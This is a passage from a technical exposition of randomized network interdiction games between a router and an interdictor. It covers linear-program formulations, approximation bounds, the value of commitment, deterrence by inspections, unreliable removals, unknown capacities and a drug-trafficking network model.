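Allowing random choices makes this game harder to solve, although it usually makes games easier by replacing a choice among separate options with a linear program. If the interdictor must remove a definite set of edges and the router sees which ones are gone, a computer can try every set of k edges and find the maximum flow that remains, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k. On the twenty-stage chain with k = 2, this requires 1,770 maximum flow calculations.

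When the interdictor chooses the set of removed edges at random, the router has to choose one flow for all the possible sets, so analyzing each set separately is not enough. The chance that a path survives depends on which edges are removed together, so it can't be calculated by adding up an amount for each edge.

A router that can redirect goods within its reserved amounts avoids this difficulty. It needs only one edge flow for the reservations and another for each set that the interdictor might remove. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin point out that, for a fixed k, these flows fit into a linear program of polynomial size. So for a fixed k, the game is hard only if the interdictor randomises and the router must commit to paths.

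Many cases can still be solved in practice. Mies and colleagues start with a few paths and a few sets of edges, solve the small linear program, and add any paths and sets that would change the answer. Finding these additions is NP-hard in general, but the lists usually stay short enough for standard software. In tests on artificial networks with up to 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the method typically finished after a few rounds, though large values of k slowed it down.

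### A limit on the average

The game becomes easy for every k if the limit applies only to the average number of removals. This is a deduction from the decomposition theorem that Matuschke proved for general systems. The interdictor chooses edge probabilities ρ and capacity prices μ to

minimise Σ μc, subject to

Σ ρ over all edges ≤ k,

Σ (ρ + μ) over the edges of λ ≥ 1, for every path λ,

with each ρ between 0 and 1 and no negative prices. The theorem guarantees a plan with these edge probabilities that blocks every path λ with probability at least 1 − Σ μ. Each tonne on λ then arrives with probability at most Σ μ, so the router can't deliver more than Σ μc on average.

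The dual shows that no interdiction plan can do better. In the dual, the router maximises S − kL with a limit of min(c, L) on each edge. Each removal stops at most L tonnes, so an average of k removals stops at most kL. By strong duality, the amount the router can guarantee equals the most that the interdictor's best plan lets through. If the interdictor's program uses potentials instead of paths, it needs only one constraint for each edge and a few more for the limits. The interval method then produces the plan.

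This is the priced game in another form. L is the break-even flow, and the program finds the removal price at which the interdictor would want to remove k edges on average. Matuschke describes the priced game as a Lagrangian relaxation of the fixed-limit game, meaning a price on each removal replaces the limit.

In the highway example, an interdictor limited to two removals per day on average can remove all three bridges on half the days and only the highway on the others. Nothing arrives on the first kind of day and 6 tonnes arrive on the second, so the average is 3 tonnes. The router can guarantee that average by sending 9 tonnes with no more than 3 on any edge.

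| Rule for the interdictor | Average delivery |
|---|---|
| Two definite edges, which the router sees | 5 |
| Random edges, at most two each day | 4 |
| Random edges, two a day on average | 3 |

With a limit of two removals on every single day, the interdictor can't remove three bridges at once, but it can still remove the highway and each bridge with probability 1/2. For example, it could remove the highway and the first bridge on half the days and the other two bridges on the rest. But goods that take the highway and the first bridge would then get through half the time instead of never, because both are removed on the same days. The router could deliver an average of 6 tonnes.

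The game is hard because a plan with given edge probabilities must remove exactly k edges every time and also block every path often enough. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The first can be met whenever the probabilities add up to k, and the second by using the decomposition theorem. With k = 1 the requirements don't conflict, because a single removal can't cut a path twice, so both kinds of limit give the same value.

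For larger k, the average limit still gives a useful approximation. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin analysed the router's program with S − kL as a shortcut for the harder game. They proved that the value with a limit on every draw exceeds the program's value by at most a factor of

1 + ⌊k/2⌋⌈k/2⌉/(k + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down and up. The factor is 1 for k = 1 and 4/3 for k = 2, which the highway example reaches exactly. For k = 10 it is about 3.3. Every known approximation gets worse roughly in proportion to k, and it remains open whether a much better one exists.

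Wang and Wang (2026), in *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints*, use a similar shortcut in a game where a defender protects random nodes of a network and an attacker tries to hit as many of its links as possible. Every set of nodes the defender draws must satisfy a limit. Wang and Wang replace the attacker's true payoff with an estimate that depends only on each node's probability of protection. The resulting plan holds the attacker's payoff to at most twice what the best plan would allow.

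## What changes if one side moves first or the other assumptions are relaxed?

With free transport and a fixed limit on removals, the game is zero-sum, so the interdictor loses nothing by announcing its random plan in advance. The priced game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game but is not zero-sum, and either player can gain by committing to a strategy before the other chooses.

### What commitment is worth

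The zero-sum version gives the router a bonus, R/p2, that it can't influence when both players choose at the same time. If the interdictor sees the flow first, the router can influence the bonus through its choice of flow, which can change what the interdictor removes. The figures below are calculated from the model's payoffs in the running example and are not published results.

Suppose the router announces its flow and can't change it afterwards. It sends 99% of the equilibrium amounts on the three risky paths and the usual tonne on s–4–t. Edge s→1 then carries 2.97 tonnes, 1→t carries 0.99 and s→3 carries 1.98, each just under its break-even flow. Every removal would lose money, so the interdictor removes nothing and all the goods arrive. The router earns

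8 × 0.99 + 7 × 1.98 + 8 × 1.98 + 8 × 1 = 45.62.

As the flow approaches the break-even limits, this payoff approaches 46, compared with 8 in equilibrium.

The router can earn at most 46 by announcing its flow first. Its payoff is u1 = p1 × (v1 − R/p2), and an interdictor who sees the flow chooses the removals that make v1 as low as possible. The router can't guarantee a v1 above 4.6, so u1 is at most 10 × 4.6 = 46. In equilibrium v1 is also 4.6, but removals cost an average of 3.8, so the router's payoff is 10 × (4.6 − 3.8) = 8. Committing to a flow barely lowers v1 and stops the interdictor from spending anything on removals.

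The interdictor can gain by committing too. Suppose it announces a plan with slightly lower probabilities than in equilibrium:

| Set removed | Probability |
|---|---|
| s→1 and s→3 | 0.69 |
| 1→t and s→3 | 0.09 |
| s→3 only | 0.01 |
| nothing | 0.21 |

This plan blocks s–1–t with probability 0.78, the detour with 0.69 and s–3–t with 0.79. Each tonne now earns the router 0.2 on s–1–t and 0.1 on the other two risky paths, so the router fills the network with 12 tonnes. On average the interdictor stops 4 × 0.78 + 2 × 0.69 + 5 × 0.79 = 8.45 tonnes. The removals cost 0.69 × 3 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.79 × 2 = 3.74, so the interdictor's payoff is 4.71 instead of 0.

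With probabilities even closer to the equilibrium ones, the interdictor's payoff approaches 4.8, which is also the most the interdictor can get. With p2 = 1, the payoff is S − T/p1 − v1. S − T/p1 can't exceed 9.4, its value when the router ignores the interdictor, and a router who responds well keeps v1 at 4.6 or more.

| | Flow sent | Flow delivered | Router's payoff | Interdictor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
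| Both choose at once | 6 | 2.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Router commits | 6 | 6 | 46 | 0 |
| Interdictor commits | 12 | 3.4 | 8 | 4.8 |

The last two rows are limits that the committing player can approach as closely as it likes. In all three rows v1 is 4.6. The player who moves second does no worse than in equilibrium, so a pipeline company could gain from publishing a binding schedule without making the attackers worse off.

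The commitment has to be binding because both players would want to break it. The router would earn 94 by sending 12 tonnes once the interdictor has stood down, and the interdictor would earn 6 by removing 1→t and s→3 for certain once the router has filled the network. A smuggler has no obvious way to make such a promise credible, but a security agency might if smugglers can observe over many months how often it inspects each road.

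### Removing edges in full view

In much of the older research, the interdictor moves first and removes a fixed set of edges instead of choosing them at random. The router sees which edges are missing and sends its goods through the rest of the network. Dahan and colleagues contrast their game with this sequential work, which includes Richard Wollmer's *Removing Arcs from a Network* (1964) and Kevin Wood's *Deterministic Network Interdiction* (1993).

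When the router can see what the interdictor has removed, the usual objective is the maximum flow that remains, which the interdictor tries to minimize within a budget B. Interdicted flow would be a useless objective here because the router never sends flow into the gaps, so the interdicted flow would be zero even when the removals reduce how much the router can send.

This is a problem with two levels, since the interdictor minimizes a quantity that the router maximizes. Wood's approach replaces the router's maximum flow with a minimum cut, so that both levels minimize. In the notation used so far, the problem is to

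minimise Σ βc over all edges, subject to

y_j − y_i ≤ β + γ for every edge i→j,

Σ γd ≤ B,

with y = 0 at s, y = 1 at t, and every variable equal to 0 or 1. The value of y shows which side of a cut each node is on. If an edge crosses from the source side to the destination side, the interdictor must either remove it (γ = 1) or count its capacity as remaining flow (β = 1).

With a budget of 5 in the running example, the interdictor removes s→1 and s→3, and only the tonne on s–4–t can still get through. Removing 1→t alone would achieve nothing, because the router would move that edge's 4 tonnes to the detour, which has room for them, and still deliver 12. But 1→t is a critical edge when the players choose at the same time, because the router then can't tell whether the edge is missing.

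Wood's program resembles the dual of the circulation problem, with γ in place of ρ and β in place of μ, but γ and β must be whole numbers, which makes the problem strongly NP-complete. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti, 2026) notes that the problem is still NP-complete on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing edges, but only in a weaker sense that depends on the numbers being large.

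If the variables can be fractions and every removal uses one unit of the budget, the program becomes the previous section's easy game, where the interdictor has a limit only on its average number of removals. In the highway example, the solution to that game was an even mixture of two definite plans, one of which exceeded the limit. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2003 approximation method by Burch, Carr and others that splits the fractional solution into two such plans and uses one of them, which may exceed the budget or let through more flow than the best plan would.

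### Deterring every shipment

A security agency may want to deter all smuggling, an aim the priced game doesn't reward. The defender in Matuschke's smuggling example has this aim and commits to random inspections just frequent enough to discourage every attack.

Write G for the smuggler's gain before the path's cost b_λ, and F for the penalty, which is at least as large as G. The smuggler can also stay at home and earn nothing, so the required probability is

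π_λ = (G − b_λ)/F.

At exactly this probability the attacker is indifferent, so a cautious defender would inspect slightly more often. Written directly, the search for the cheapest sufficient plan is a linear program with a variable for every set of edges and a constraint for every path. In an ordinary network, the decomposition theorem reduces it to one variable per edge:

minimise Σ dρ over all edges, subject to

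Σ ρ over the edges of λ ≥ π_λ, for every path λ,

with each ρ between 0 and 1. The interval method then turns the edge probabilities into a plan. The constraints for paths can again be replaced by potentials, which now rise from 0 at s to G/F at t.

If F equals G, the required probability is 1 − b_λ/G, the chance of interdiction that removes a router's profit when p1 = G. The program is then the dual of the circulation problem without capacity prices. With G = F = 10 in the running example, the defender inspects s→1, 1→t and s→3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8, as before. It must also inspect one edge of s–4–t with probability 0.8, at an average cost of 4, which raises the total cost from 3.8 to 7.8. In the priced game the interdictor ignores that path because it carries only 1 tonne, but here even one shipment counts as a failure. Doubling the penalty halves every required probability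 and lowers the total cost to 3.9.

The plan works only if the defender can commit to it. When nobody smuggles, inspections only waste money, so a defender choosing at the same time as the attacker would rather not inspect, and the attacker would then start smuggling again. The plan is also worth its cost only if smuggling would have harmed the defender by more than the plan costs, a comparison that the linear program leaves out.

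### Paying for transport on delivery

If the router pays for transport only when goods arrive, the transport cost depends on the interdictor's removals as well as the flow. The zero-sum transformation no longer works, because it moves this cost into the interdictor's payoff on the assumption that the interdictor can't affect it.

The problem can be avoided if every path has the same cost α. Each delivered tonne then earns p1 − α and each lost tonne earns nothing, so the game is the same as one with free transport and goods worth p1 − α. In that game, the optimal flows are equilibrium strategies for the router, but not the only ones.

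The paths in the running example have different costs, so this doesn't apply there. In one equilibrium, the router sends all 12 tonnes and the interdictor always removes s→1 and s→3. The router loses 11 tonnes every time but pays nothing for them, and still earns 8 from s–4–t. The interdictor stops 11 tonnes at a cost of 5 and earns 6. No other set of removals earns more against this flow. So with payment on delivery, the interdictor doesn't need to randomise, its payoff is positive, and the flow on s→1 and s→3 is far above break-even.

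### Removals that sometimes fail

An attempted removal may fail, as when an inspector misses a hidden cargo. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the interdictor pays for it either way. The outcome then depends on q. Washburn and Wood's game also allows for missed detections, but here the interdictor can remove several edges.

Removing an edge that carries f tonnes now earns p2 × q × f on average, so the break-even flow rises from d/p2 to d/(p2 × q). To block a path with probability π, the interdictor must remove one of its edges with probability π/q. If π/q is at most 1 for every path, these requirements are still affine, and the existence theorem of Dahan and colleagues provides a suitable plan for any acyclic network. The rest of the equilibrium proof then still holds. With q = 0.9 in the running example, the interdictor removes s→3 with probability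 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and the router sends 2.22 tonnes over it instead of 2. The interdictor still earns nothing and the router still earns 8.

If q is below π, the router still profits even if the interdictor targets an arc every day. With q = 0.5, a tonne on s–3–t earns the router an average of 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 when the interdictor targets s→3 every day. The router therefore sends 5 tonnes, the most the path can carry. The interdictor stops an average of 2.5 tonnes at a cost of 2, so it earns 0.5. Targeting 3→t as well would stop another 1.25 tonnes on average but cost 5. On this path, the interdictor does better with unreliable inspectors than with perfect ones, because the router sends more goods when inspections can fail.

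In other networks, removing a second edge of the same path may be worthwhile as a backup. The proof then fails because it relies on the interdictor never removing two edges of a path the router uses. The theorem also doesn't apply directly if some edges have more reliable inspectors than others, since the chance of blocking a path then depends on which edge the interdictor chooses.

### Unknown capacities and routes

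The interdictor needs to know the capacities to decide which edges are worth attacking. Suppose it believes that s→3 can carry either 1 tonne or 5, with equal probability, and the router knows which. In one equilibrium, the interdictor removes s→3 with probability 0.8, as before, and the router sends 1 tonne when the capacity is 1 and 3 tonnes when it is 5. The average is 2 tonnes, which makes the interdictor indifferent. The break-even level now limits the flow the interdictor expects on an edge, but the actual flow can exceed it.

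The circulation problem can be extended to this case by giving each possible network its own flow and limiting only the average flow on each edge to d/p2. But the interdictor must use one random plan for all the networks. The required probability of a path is affine in each network, so the plan has to meet the highest of several affine requirements. The highest can come from a different network for each path, so the total requirement for two paths may fall when they swap endings. Such a fall would violate both the conservation law and the weaker inequality that Matuschke uses for requirements that aren't affine. Neither theorem then guarantees that a plan exists, and it may be impossible to combine the edge probabilities into one.

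Gupta and colleagues study unknown routes and capacities in a leader–follower model of drug trafficking. They start from a published network of Central America with 156 nodes and 1,006 edges, with Colombia as the source and Mexico as the destination. Because the evidence for its edges is weak and it has no capacities, they generate 2,560 versions by varying how many long-distance links to keep, how densely to connect nearby places and how to distribute traffic among the edges. For each version, they use a linear program to choose edge flows to match estimates of the drugs passing through each region. They keep the 230 networks whose regional totals differ from the available data by no more than 50% on average.

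The interdictor removes nodes within a budget, and the traffickers then send the maximum flow through the remaining network. An integer program similar to Wood's finds the best nodes to remove in each network. A second version finds a single set of nodes to remove from all 230 networks that minimizes the largest flow remaining in any of them.

The first few removals reduced the flow the most. With small budgets, however, the best nodes to remove differed greatly between networks, so a plan based on a single map could easily target the wrong places. A single set of nodes performed almost as well as the separate solutions when budgets were small, but less well when they were large. A core group of nodes appeared in the solutions for many networks and budgets.

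These results probably overstate how much removals would reduce trafficking. The linear program's flows also serve as the edge capacities, so every route is already full before the interdictor acts. Real traffickers could move goods to routes with spare capacity. The model also gives every node the same removal cost, because Gupta and colleagues had no reliable cost data.

### A router who misjudges the costs

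The router may also lack information. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, study an evader who doesn't know the cost of crossing each edge and estimates it with machine learning. This is another leader–follower model. The interdictor, who knows both the true costs and the estimates, adds known delays to a few edges. The evader sees the delays and takes the path with the lowest estimated total cost, including the delays.

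Such an estimator is usually trained to predict as accurately as possible. Decision-focused learning instead trains it to minimize the extra cost of the paths chosen from its predictions. This can fail when an interdictor intervenes. Suppose two paths have true costs of 4 and 6 and estimated costs of 1 and 9. The evader correctly chooses the first path, so decision-focused training leaves the estimates unchanged. If the interdictor then adds a delay of 3 to the first path, its true cost rises to 7 but its estimated cost rises only to 4, so the evader stays on it even though the second path has a true cost of 6. Hartmann and Naghizadeh propose adding delays to the training examples, either at random or where they would do the most harm.

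They tested the methods on a 5 × 5 grid with 70 possible paths and on a road network of Anaheim, California, with 416 nodes and 914 edges. The interdictor could delay five edges. They measured how much more the evader paid than if it had known the true costs:

| Network and difficulty of estimating costs | Results with an interdictor |
|---|---|
| Grid, easier | Similar averages for all methods, but decision-focused learning varied more |
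| Grid, harder | Decision-focused learning was about 13 percentage points worse than ordinary training; adding delays made it 3 to 6 points better |
| Anaheim, easier | Ordinary training beat every other method |
| Anaheim, harder | Every decision-focused method beat ordinary training by at least 100 points |

Decision-focused learning without added delays did badly in the harder grid test but well in the harder Anaheim test. Adding delays to the training examples did not always make it better than ordinary training. Each setting had only five simulations, and all the costs were artificial.

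When both sides choose at the same time, a mistaken estimate can help the router. Suppose the router in the running example thinks s–3–t costs 4 per tonne instead of 2, and the interdictor knows this. Blocking the path with probability 0.6 is then enough to make the router indifferent. The router still sends 2 tonnes, and each actually earns 10 × 0.4 − 2 = 2, so the mistake gains the router 4. If the router thinks the path costs 1, the interdictor blocks it with probability 0.9 and the router loses 1 on each tonne. A pessimistic router gains here largely because the interdictor needs to remove fewer edges, as with a router that commits to a cautious flow.

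### Players who dislike risk

An interdictor who dislikes risk would rather have a certain payoff than a gamble with the same average.

The equilibrium still holds if the router sends the same optimal flow every day. The interdictor then earns exactly zero from every set in its plan, so it bears no risk, and it could not earn more by removing any other set.

Risk matters if the router varies its flow around the same average. Suppose the router sends 5 tonnes along s–3–t on two days in five and nothing on the other three. An interdictor who removes s→3 then gains 3 on each of those two days and loses 2 on each of the others. A cautious interdictor would leave the edge alone, and the router would then want to send more. The proof that describes every equilibrium treats a random flow and its average as equivalent, so it fails for a cautious interdictor.

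Even the basic equilibrium fails if the router dislikes risk. Against the minimal-element plan, sending the usual 6 tonnes earns −4 with probability 0.7, 16 with probability 0.1 and 46 with probability 0.2. The average is 8, but the router can earn 8 for certain by sending only the tonne on s–4–t. A cautious router would do that, and the interdictor would then have no reason to remove edges.
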